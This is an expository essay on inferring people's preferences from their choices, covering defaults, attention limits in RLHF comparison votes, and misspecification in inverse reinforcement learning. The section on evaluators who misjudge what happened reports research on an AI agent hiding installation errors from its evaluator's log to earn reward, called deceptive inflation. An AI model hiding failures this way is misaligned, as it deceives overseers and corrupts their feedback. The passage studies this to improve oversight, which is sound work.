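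When all four cereals are in stock, the shopper finds oats and bran and picks bran. When the oats sell out, muesli takes their place and she picks muesli. When the bran sells out too, granola takes its place and she picks granola. She never picks muesli when oats are in stock, because muesli is then in the other aisle, and she buys oats when the shop has only oats and muesli. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore puts oats above muesli. The attention argument correctly puts muesli above oats. Her choice changed from bran to muesli when the oats sold out, so she prefers bran to oats, and from muesli to granola when the bran sold out, so she prefers muesli to bran.

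Bernheim and Rangel could reply that they define welfare by choices and make no claim about a hidden preference. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* treats this as an advantage, because the rule doesn't need assumptions about people's objectives that may be impossible to verify. But an assistant that used the rule to do this woman's shopping would bring her oats when she would rather have muesli. According to Masatlioglu and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel have also said that the observer should make allowances if a person is known to believe they are choosing from a different set of options. To make allowances for the aisles, the observer has to know about them, and can't learn about them from the woman's purchases without assuming something about attention.

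### People who ignore the default

Often the observer sees each person choose only once. Suppose an employer automatically enrols half its new staff in a pension and lets them opt out, while the other half must sign up if they want to join. In the first group, 80 per cent end up enrolled, compared with 30 per cent in the second. The observer doesn't know what any individual would have done in the other group.

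Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much the observer can still learn. They assume that the default doesn't change what people want, that the groups facing each default are alike, and that anyone who would choose the same option under either default prefers it. They also assume that if a default changes someone's choice, it moves them to the default option.

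It follows that the 30 per cent who sign up would also have stayed enrolled automatically, and the 20 per cent who opt out would also have failed to sign up. The remaining 50 per cent go along with whatever the default is. Among the half of the staff who ignore the default, the share who prefer the pension is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.20}=60\text{ per cent}.$$

The observer knows nothing about the preferences of the other half. If none of them prefer the pension, 30 per cent of the whole staff prefer it, and if all of them do, 80 per cent prefer it.

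If some people react against defaults, signing up when enrolment isn't automatic and opting out when it is, they inflate both the 30 per cent and the 20 per cent by the same amount. If they make up a tenth of the staff, only 20 per cent would always enrol and 10 per cent never would, so the share who enrol among people who ignore the default rises from 60 to 67 per cent. The 60 per cent is therefore a minimum. If the number of contrary people is unknown, the range for the whole staff runs from 10 to 100 per cent, which is almost useless. Contrary people can even produce a majority for the less popular option under both defaults. If 70 per cent stay enrolled when enrolment is automatic and 60 per cent sign up when it isn't, as few as 30 per cent might want the pension.

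Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large health care and insurance firm that switched to automatic enrolment in April 1998. The share of new employees who enrolled rose from 49.1 per cent before the switch to 85.9 per cent afterwards.

| Assumption, added to the first three | Prefer the pension, invented firm (%) | Prefer the pension, real firm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10 to 100 | 35.0 to 100 |
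| Defaults pull only towards themselves | 30 to 80 | 49.1 to 85.9 |
| Also, people who ignore the default like the pension at least as much as the rest | 30 to 60 | 49.1 to 77.7 |
| Also, both groups like it equally | 60 | 77.7 |
| Also, both groups like it equally among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | – | 75.0 |
| Also, people override the default when enough is at stake for them | – | 69.2 |

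The last three rows give a single number because each adds an assumption about how employees' preferences relate to their susceptibility to the default. The fourth row looks doubtful for this firm because, in groups where more employees ignored the default, a larger share of those who ignored it preferred the pension. Both shares were about 40 percentage points higher among the best-paid staff than among the worst-paid. This somewhat supports the third row, under which at least 22 per cent of employees would rather not have the pension.

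People who ignore the default may still be making a mistake. Young, low-paid employees were the least likely to prefer the pension. They may have been too impatient to save, in which case their consistent refusals don't show what they want. Or they may have expected to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions. Goldin and Reck favour the second explanation, because a group's preference for the pension correlated closely with its tendency to stay for two years. This is reassuring, though impatient people might also change jobs more often, which could produce the same correlation.

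An observer can learn what some of the people who follow a default want by making the default easier to ignore. Suppose the employer in the invented example simplifies its forms, and now 35 per cent sign up when they have to opt in and 65 per cent stay in when they are enrolled automatically. The share who ignore the default has risen from 50 to 70 per cent. Of the extra 20 points, 5 are people who want the pension and 15 are people who don't, so a quarter of those who stopped following the default want it. The possible share of all staff who want the pension narrows to between 35 and 65 per cent. This assumes that the simpler forms don't change what people want.

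### Comparisons that train language models

Developers of language models often show people two responses and ask which is better. They fit a reward function to their choices and then train the language model to score highly on it. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is noisy rationality applied to two options, with the log-odds of picking one response over the other equal to the difference in their rewards.

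Xing argues that this formula overlooks attention, and replaces it with the one from the canteen example:

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

Here $R$ is the reward people would assign after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ is low when a difference is hard to see, and the term $\eta_{ij}$ covers habits such as favouring whichever response comes first. The formula comes from a theory in which information takes effort to acquire, and people acquire less of it when the effort is greater. Xing derives the formula exactly for one special case and otherwise treats it as an assumption.

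Suppose evaluators split evenly between a plain, correct answer and a fluent answer with a subtle error. This could happen for three reasons. The evaluators may consider the answers equally good. The correct answer may be far better, but $\beta$ is zero because nobody spotted the error. Or the correct answer may be better by 1, with $\beta$ equal to 1, and a pull of 1 towards fluent writing cancels the difference. The Bradley–Terry model allows only the first explanation. The second is the most worrying for anyone training a machine, because serious errors can be the hardest to notice.

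More votes won't determine the rewards, because any rewards can fit the votes if the pulls can be any size, as in the canteen. Even without pulls, the votes determine only the product of attention and the gap in reward.

The observer needs many more votes when attention is low, even if they know exactly how low it is. Suppose there are no pulls and the observer wants to know whether one response is better than another by 1 or worse by 1, with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in either case. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 votes when $\beta$ is 1 and at least 325 when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is zero, no number of votes is enough.

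Developers can remove some effects, such as that of position, by showing responses in both orders. If the log-odds of choosing a response are 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average of 1 is free of the effect of position, provided that people pay equal attention in both cases. Swapping the order doesn't remove the effect of fluent writing, because a response is equally fluent in either position. Developers would also have to decide whether fluency is a distraction or something people want. Goldin and Reck's method requires the same kind of decision, because some changes in choice reflect what people want rather than a framing effect, as when someone picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer.

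### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Varying attention can make the Bradley–Terry model wrong even when there are no pulls. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators can easily see that B is better than C, but find it hard to see that A is better than either. The last column below shows the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model's predictions if each pair gets the same number of votes.

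| Pair | True gap | $\beta$ | Votes for the better response (%) | Prediction of the fitted model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60 | 47 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60 | 73 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88 | 75 |

A majority of evaluators picks the better response in every pair, but the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model assumes that all differences are equally easy to see, so B's large margin over C raises its fitted reward above A's. Collecting more votes would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Counting how many pairs each response wins would give the right order here, but framing effects could make the majorities wrong too.

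The observer can tell from the votes in the table that no single scale of rewards fits them exactly. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so a single scale would require 2.4 for A over C, but the observed figure is only 0.4. In general, some reward function fits the votes exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. If the log-odds are differences in reward, they cancel around any loop. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, the observer can give one response a score of zero and find the other scores by adding log-odds along any path, since all paths give the same answer.

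As in the canteen, the votes can pass this test even when there are pulls. If attention is constant and evaluators have a fixed liking $b_i$ for the format of response $i$, the scores $\beta R_i+b_i$ fit the votes perfectly, and a developer who trains on those scores will reward good formatting as though it were good content.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. No single scale of rewards can represent about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, this share averaged 2.5 per cent and reached 4.2 per cent in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

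This is fairly good evidence that giving each model a single score doesn't explain the votes, although the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). It is much weaker evidence of limited attention, because pooling votes from people with different tastes can produce the same pattern. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even if everyone pays full attention. The departure from a single scale was also small, with the best one losing only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. But the fitted scores could still be far from what voters want, because the test can't detect influences such as voters' liking for a format.

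### Response times and gaze

Other measurements might distinguish a close call from a hidden difference even if votes can't. Xing looked for such measurements in an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap in every trial, on a scale from 0 to 3.

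People differed widely in how well they saw the gap. Estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so at the smallest gap above zero the least sensitive person would be right about 61 per cent of the time and the most sensitive about 94 per cent. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

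For the same gap, each extra second a person spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one more step of real difference. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose.

These results show that response times contain information that choices lack, but using that information to infer a reward requires an assumption about how response times depend on reward. Xing could check that quick answers went with large gaps because the experimenters had set the gaps, but nobody sets the gap in quality between two essays. If evaluators are slow and evenly split, the essays may be equally good, or the evaluators may have searched for an error and missed it. If they are quick and nearly unanimous, the difference may be obvious, or they may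 share a strong habit. The relabelling argument still applies too. If the planner produces response times as well as choices, a planner that first undoes the relabelling will produce the same times for the false reward, and the observer needs an assumption of this kind to exclude it.

Eye-tracking is more useful for the shopper with the laptops. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that if the observer has independent evidence that the shopper considered Y, then picking X shows that the shopper prefers X to Y, without the observer having to wait for Y to sell out. This helps when people's choices are perfectly consistent, because the theory otherwise implies nothing about their preferences. But the shopper may have glanced at Y without taking it in, and the observer still has to assume that people pick the best of the options they consider.

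Developers can also try to raise evaluators' attention directly. Suppose an assistant points out the error in the fluent answer, and evaluators go from an even split to 90 per cent in favour of the correct one. They had probably missed the error before. Xing's analysis implies that such help is valuable to the extent that it raises $\beta$ on the comparisons that matter. But a persuasive assistant could produce the same swing by adding a pull towards the answer it argues for, so the developer would want to know whether evaluators also change their minds when the assistant criticises a correct answer.

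### Evaluators who misjudge what happened

Attentive evaluators can still go wrong if they see only part of what a machine did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that evaluators are noisily rational but compare what they believe happened. The log-odds that an evaluator prefers one behaviour to another therefore depend on the expected reward of each, given what the evaluator saw.

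Suppose an AI agent installs some software and shows the evaluator a log. If the log contains no errors, the evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the installation worked and a 10 per cent chance that it failed and the agent hid the messages. Call the rewards for these outcomes $s$ and $h$, and let a failure that appears in the log have a reward of 0. If the evaluator prefers a clean log to a visible failure 83 per cent of the time, and $\beta$ is 1, then

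$$0.9\,s+0.1\,h=1.6.$$

The evaluator may value success at 2 and a hidden failure at −2, or may value both at 1.6. A developer who ignores the evaluator's beliefs will give every clean log a reward of 1.6, so the agent will earn as much by hiding an error as by avoiding it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, and prove conditions under which training on such feedback leads to it. Training can also lead to what they call overjustification, in which the agent accepts a lower true reward to make a better impression.

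A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator trusts a second agent less and thinks a clean log from it is equally likely to hide a failure or record a success. If they are indifferent between that log and a visible failure, then $0.5s+0.5h=0$, which together with the earlier equation gives $s=2$ and $h=-2$. Lang and colleagues show that feedback combined with known beliefs sometimes determines the reward up to a constant, but that ambiguity remains in other realistic cases.

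Inferring the right values depends on modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly. If the developer thought the evaluator gave the first agent a 70 per cent chance of success, when the evaluator actually gave it 90, the same feedback would imply values of 4 and −4, twice the true ones. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore look for conditions under which a less precise model of beliefs would be enough. They tentatively suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model could be adapted to stand in for evaluators' beliefs.

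Beliefs of this sort are easier to investigate than most hidden parts of a planner. The developer can ask evaluators how likely it is that an installation failed and test whether a model of their beliefs predicts their answers. This approach assumes that evaluators report their beliefs honestly and rely on the same beliefs when they compare logs.

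## What happens when the assumption about rationality is wrong

The student with the late paper started four weeks before the deadline. If an observer assumes that the student underestimated the work by at most $u$ weeks, the range of possible target dates is $u$ weeks wide. A lower limit narrows this range but can make it more likely to miss the student's real target. For example, if underestimates among students who start four weeks ahead vary evenly between zero and four weeks, the range contains the real target half the time with a limit of two weeks, but only a quarter of the time with a limit of one week.

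Every restriction on the planner shrinks the identified set and makes the true reward more likely to lie outside it. An observer can't tell from the behaviour when the true reward has been excluded, because the student would have started on the same day under either explanation.

More data can make the observer more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose the person in the canteen likes B more than A by 0.5, but A comes first on the counter, which creates a pull of 1.5 towards it. The log-odds of picking A are then 1, so they pick it 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes no pulls and a $\beta$ of 1 will estimate that A is better by 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate is about 0 to 2 after 20 meals and 0.9 to 1.1 after 2,000, by which point the observer is almost certain of the wrong ranking.

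*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) starts from the point that machine learning methods are generally good at predicting what people can observe, but less helpful for finding the values of hidden variables. The canteen example shows the same weakness, because the observer predicts the choices perfectly but gets the hidden variable, the reward, backwards.

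### Which errors the usual planners tolerate

Whether misspecification is manageable depends on whether a mostly accurate planner leads to a mostly accurate reward. To study this, write $p$ for the person's real planner and $\hat p$ for the one the observer assumes. The person has reward $R$, and the observer settles on some $\hat R$ that explains the behaviour:

$$\hat p(\hat R)=p(R).$$

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call $\hat p$ robust to this error, within a distance $\epsilon$, if four conditions hold:

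- Whenever $\hat p(R_1)=p(R_2)$, the two rewards are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
- Whenever $\hat p(R_1)=\hat p(R_2)$, they are also at most $\epsilon$ apart, so the observer would have done well if the assumed planner had been correct.
- $\hat p$ can produce every policy that $p$ can, so the observer never sees behaviour they consider impossible.
- The two planners are different.

An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), used two all-or-nothing standards instead of a distance. Under the weaker standard, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true reward. Under the stronger one, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. The paper covers the perfect optimiser, the noisily rational person, and the entropy-maximising person, who gets a bonus for varied behaviour.

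| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None (the ranking is ambiguous even without an error) |
| Noisily rational | Any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Entropy-maximising | A class with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

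Noisy rationality does best because an observer who assumes it treats the most frequent action as the best one, which is right for anyone who takes the best action most often, whatever the exact frequencies. The inferred sizes of the rewards can still be wrong. Suppose a person picks their favourite dish 60 per cent of the time, their second choice 30 per cent and their third 10 per cent, however much they like each one. If the dishes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to them, the observer will identify the favourite but will infer that the second dish lies 61 per cent of the way from the worst to the best, when it really lies 90 per cent of the way. An assistant using this reward would choose a 75 per cent chance of the favourite and a 25 per cent chance of the worst over the second dish, but the person would prefer the second dish.

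These results are exact, so the planners in the table are the only ones tolerated when the reward can be anything. A person with a consistent bias, such as someone who keeps joining gyms but never exercises, often takes the wrong action most of the time. Assuming noisy rationality therefore works despite a wide range of noise, but not despite the kinds of mistake that make human behaviour hard to interpret.

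### A tiny error in the discount factor

None of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper uses a three-state construction to show that nearly correct values don't guarantee even similar results, contrary to what they presumed in 2023. Here is that construction with invented places and numbers.

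A person can go straight home from the office, for a reward of 0, or go to the gym first. They discount the second step by 0.95. Take any reward function $R_1$, add $0.95x$ to the reward for going to the gym, and subtract $x$ from the reward for going home afterwards. This is potential shaping, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. With $x=200$, for example:

| Reward function | Going to the gym | Going home afterwards | Total at 0.95 | Total at 0.96 |
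|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $R_2$ | 191 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the person has $R_2$ and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.96. The observer expects anyone with $R_2$ to go straight home, sees the person choose the gym, and rules out the true reward. The observer may instead infer $R_1$, which fits the behaviour but favours the gym at 0.96, where the true reward favours going home. A different choice of rewards produces the same conflict at the person's own discount factor. A more accurate estimate of the discount factor wouldn't remove the problem. The total changes by the error in the discount factor multiplied by $x$, so an error half as large has the same effect when $x$ is twice as large.

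To measure how far apart two rewards are, Skalse and Abate first remove any differences that don't affect behaviour and scale both rewards to the same length. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. A distance of 0.5 is large, since it is the distance between any definite preference and complete indifference. They call rewards this far apart nearly orthogonal, but their formula gives an angle of 60 degrees, not 90.

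How much this matters depends on the size of the rewards. The example needs rewards of around 200 that almost cancel. If no reward can exceed 1 in magnitude, $R_2$ shrinks to about 0.955 and −1, and the two routes differ by only 0.005. The observer may still recommend the wrong route, but this makes little difference to the person. It still counts as a serious error under the distance, which does not depend on scale. More can be at stake over long periods, because errors in discounting compound. For example, a reward 50 steps away counts for 69 per cent more with a discount factor of 0.96 than with 0.95.

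Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. Someone who barely prefers A might pick A 51 per cent of the time, while someone who barely prefers B might pick A 49 per cent of the time. Setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't prevent this, because potential shaping can make a reward function large without giving the person any more reason to choose one option over another.

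Restricting the reward function can help. For instance, if the observer knows that only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the true reward has to satisfy the restriction, so the observer now risks making a wrong assumption about the reward instead of about the planner.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward with a few unknown parameters, $\theta$, and assume that unlimited data from a correct planner would determine them. They ask how the error in $\theta$ depends on the error in the planner.

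In the worst case, a slightly wrong assumption about a person's rationality can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For any planner the observer assumes and any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, Hong and colleagues construct a real planner that is almost identical to the assumed one but leads to a squared error of more than half the maximum possible. In their example, a person choosing a number between 0 and 1 picks 1, so the observer infers that they like high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers but greatly overrates an interval around 1, which is so narrow that it hardly affects their behaviour overall. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to see.

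Their positive result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Let $\pi$ be the person's policy and $\hat\pi_\theta$ the policy the observer would expect if the parameters were $\theta$. The divergence, averaged over the states the person visits, is

$$D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}.$$

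With unlimited data, the best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$ are those that minimise $D$. Hong and colleagues' condition, strong log-concavity, implies that $D$ curves upwards from its minimum at some minimum rate $c$. The true parameters $\theta^*$ therefore satisfy

$$D(\theta^*)-D(\hat\theta)\;\ge\;\frac c2\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

Since $D(\hat\theta)$ can't be negative,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\,D(\theta^*).$$

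Hong and colleagues impose the condition on both planners, but the argument here holds if only the assumed planner meets it, and the observer can check that. The squared error is at most proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the upper bound on the error itself by about 30 per cent.

In the canteen example, the observer inferred a gap of 1 when the true gap was −0.5, a squared error of 2.25. $D(\theta^*)$ is about 0.26, and if gaps can only lie between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.2. The bound is then about 2.6, only slightly above the actual squared error. But the observer can't calculate the bound, because $D(\theta^*)$ depends on the true reward, and the quantity they can calculate, $D(\hat\theta)$, is zero because the wrong reward fits the choices perfectly.

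The bound is also compatible with Skalse and Abate's results. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, they fit the behaviour equally well, so $D$ is flat between them and $c$ must be zero. The condition therefore excludes the ambiguity that made a small error in the discount factor so damaging. The condition can also fail without potential shaping. In one of Hong and colleagues' small grids, with a parameter between 0 and 10, going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so someone who keeps going up could have a high value or a low one.

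Limits on the divergence can also be derived for particular biases, but they can be very loose. For discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, five actions and rewards of up to 4, the limit is about 670, whereas a divergence of 0.26 was enough to reverse the preference in the canteen.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person tried to reach a goal worth 3 without falling into lava, and could settle for a safer stop worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were too short-sighted. The observer assumed noisy rationality and inferred the value of the goal, choosing from 64 values between 1 and 4. Small divergences led to small errors in every grid, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in a spacecraft-landing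 game, where the observer used 10,000 observations to infer the position of the landing pad.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually changed the observer's planner from a near-optimal one into this imitation. As they did, the observer's estimate of the pad's position became more accurate. This is some evidence that real biases needn't cause disproportionate errors. But the observer had to infer only one number, and every change moved the planner directly towards the right answer. A psychologist improving a model of human behaviour doesn't know the right answer in advance, and may correct one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it.

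### Options the person never had

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a person likes dish C less than A or B, but A and B have sold out by the time they reach the canteen. They take C because the only other dish left is one they like even less. An observer who thinks A and B were still available will conclude that C is their favourite.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) tested mistakes of this kind in four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred the reward assuming they had chosen from a different set of routes. Regret in the table is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set, so it can be negative. Each row averages 24 cases.

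| Routes the robot assumed | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's route. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. That row is the only one where the person's choice can be the *worst* of all the routes the robot considers. When it is, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants, for instance that they like long routes through lava. A wrong set of options can therefore bring back the sign reversals that noisy rationality with a positive $\beta$ was supposed to rule out.

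Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the disastrous combination less likely. Assuming too many can still lead to regret, as the fourth row shows. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have been better. The robot assumed the person had considered that route and rejected it, which led to a regret of 0.67.

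Short-sightedness can have the same effect as a missing option. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see the one at the top. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

### Averaging over several planners

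An observer who doubts any single planner can assign a probability to each of several and average over them, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* did in 2026. This avoids relying on one assumption, but when planners explain the behaviour equally well, their relative weights still depend on the starting probabilities.

If one planner fits the behaviour even slightly better than another, the opposite problem arises. Suppose a person picks A 75 per cent of the time. One planner, with its reward, predicts 73 per cent and another predicts 70 per cent. Both are wrong, but after 2,000 choices Bayesian averaging will typically favour the first by almost 30,000 to one. The observer has effectively gone back to a single planner, chosen for its predictions. Its reward may be the worse of the two, since in Shah and colleagues' experiments the method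 that predicted best inferred a nearly worthless reward.

The observer could slow this down by giving the data less weight, but would then learn more slowly when one of the planners was right. They could also add more planners, which takes more computation and widens the range of possible rewards. Neither change helps if every planner leaves out the same bias.

### Acting on the whole identified set

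The observer can instead keep every reward in the identified set and choose an action that does tolerably well under all of them. Suppose an assistant must choose when to remind the student to start the next five-week paper. If the student underestimated the last one by $u'$ weeks, the right time is $4+u'$ weeks before the deadline. Let the loss be the number of weeks by which the reminder misses the right time. Under the minimax-regret rule, the assistant then chooses the middle of the range of possible right times. The last column shows what happens if the student really underestimates by three weeks.

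| Assumed limit on the underestimate (weeks) | Possible right times (weeks before deadline) | Reminder | Promised maximum loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 to 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The narrowest assumption about rationality leads to the best predicted result but the worst actual one. A wider assumption disadvantages students who estimate correctly and were content to be a week late. With a limit of four weeks, they get their reminder two weeks too early.

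A more cautious assistant might refuse to do anything that could leave the student worse off, but then it would usually do nothing. Any change could be harmful as long as the set of possible rewards includes one under which the student's present behaviour is the best possible. To help people avoid their mistakes, an assistant therefore has to accept some risk of overruling a choice that wasn't a mistake.

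Caution also works only if the set is informative. If the set includes a reward and its opposite, the half-regret bound still applies. The guaranteed maximum holds only if the true reward is in the set, as the first two rows show. An observer who is unsure of the limit can report each recommendation's breakdown point, but someone still has to judge whether the real bias is below it.

### Testing the planner's predictions

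Some wrong assumptions lead to wrong predictions, which the observer can catch. Xing (2026) caught one by testing chatbot votes and finding that no single scale of rewards fitted them. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot should fall back on a safe policy whenever a person does something it had considered impossible. Under noisy rationality, however, every available action has some chance of happening, so only actions outside the assumed set would trigger the fallback. For all other actions, the designer has to decide how unlikely behaviour must be before the robot switches to the safe policy. The designer also has to choose that policy, which is difficult without knowing what the person wants.

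The most useful tests put the person in a new situation. In the gym example, suppose the journey home now takes an extra step, with no reward of its own, so that the −200 arrives one step later. At a discount factor of 0.95, going to the gym is now worth

$$191-0.95^2\times200=10.5.$$

The observer who settled on $R_1$ still expects a gym visit to be worth 1. If the observer assumes the person is noisily rational with a $\beta$ of 1, they predict a visit 73 per cent of the time, but the person goes almost every time. The observer could not have discovered this error by watching the original journey for longer.

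Such tests take time, and some would expose people to bad outcomes just to see how they react. The tests also can't detect a relabelled reward, which fits the behaviour in every environment. Even when the model fails a test, the observer can repair it in several ways. After the longer journey, they could correct the discount factor, or keep it at 0.96 and conclude that the person enjoys the extra step. A journey with two extra steps could help to separate these explanations, but only if the observer assumes that the person would enjoy the second extra step as much as the first.

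## Whether the missing assumption is a fact or a value judgement

Every successful inference so far has needed an assumption that couldn't be inferred from behaviour, such as a limit on how badly the student underestimates the work. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The name suggests that they are value judgements, which no discovery in psychology could replace. But they might instead be factual claims about human psychology, which researchers could check.

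### From agreement to shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour doesn't determine a person's reward function, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.
2. People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree.
3. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.
4. These assumptions are normative.

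The theorem supports step 1, which extends to simple explanations because a sensible pair and its sign reversal are similarly complex. Step 2 seems right too. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong points out that people often agree that someone is angry, or that being drunk makes people less rational. Their agreement is imperfect but much better than chance.

Step 3 is less secure, because besides watching behaviour, people know some of their own wants from the inside and can judge others by imagining themselves in the same position. But this works only if other people are built in a similar way. People can't establish that by watching others, since a person with the opposite wants and a reversed planner would behave identically. So people still need a shared assumption.

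Step 4 is the weakest. The flat image on a person's retina fits endlessly many solid shapes, yet people agree about the shapes they see, partly because human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above. This assumption doesn't come from the image, but it is a claim about the world that is usually true, and nobody would call it a value judgement.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "normative" because the assumptions concern which reward functions are more likely and what counts as roughly rational. A belief about which rewards are likely is descriptive, and a belief about rationality can be too. For example, "people usually pick the dish they like better" describes what people do without setting a standard for how they ought to choose, and that description is enough to rule out a sign reversal.

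*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests building assumptions of this kind into machines, such as that regret is bad, or that what people say they want should mostly agree with what they do. The assumption about speech could turn out to be false. The one about regret sounds like a value judgement, but an observer could restate it as the factual claim that people tend to regret choices that went against what they wanted.

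### Hume's gap

David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this, with the reward function as the "ought" and behaviour as the "is".

The comparison is misleading if the reward function represents what a person in fact wants. An anthropologist can report that someone wants to eat raw eel without implying that anyone ought to eat or provide it. A factual question also remains factual when the evidence can't settle it. If fossils don't show what colour a dinosaur was, a palaeontologist might assume that it resembled its living relatives, which goes beyond the evidence but is still a factual claim about the dinosaur.

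Hume's gap does appear when an assistant acts. "The smoker wants a cigarette" doesn't imply "the assistant should give her one", however certain the observer is of what she wants. The gap also appears when the observer has to decide which of several impulses to count. If the smoker craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't, an observer could know everything about the craving and the wish and still have to decide which should guide the assistant. If "reward function" means whatever ought to guide the assistant, Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison is fair, because a claim about her reward is partly a claim about what should matter.

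Another of Armstrong's posts, *Learning values, or defining them?*, contrasts two questions that may never be settled. One is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. The other is whether Argentina properly won its 1986 World Cup match against England, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. The teapot question has a factual answer even if nobody ever looks. Everyone already knows the relevant facts about the match, and the answer depends on what they mean by winning. If a person's reward is like the teapot, the theorem describes an observer's ignorance, but if it is like the match, there may be nothing left to discover.

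### Disagreement about what is rational

People also judge rationality differently, and not always because they know different facts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Miller attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in experience or information.

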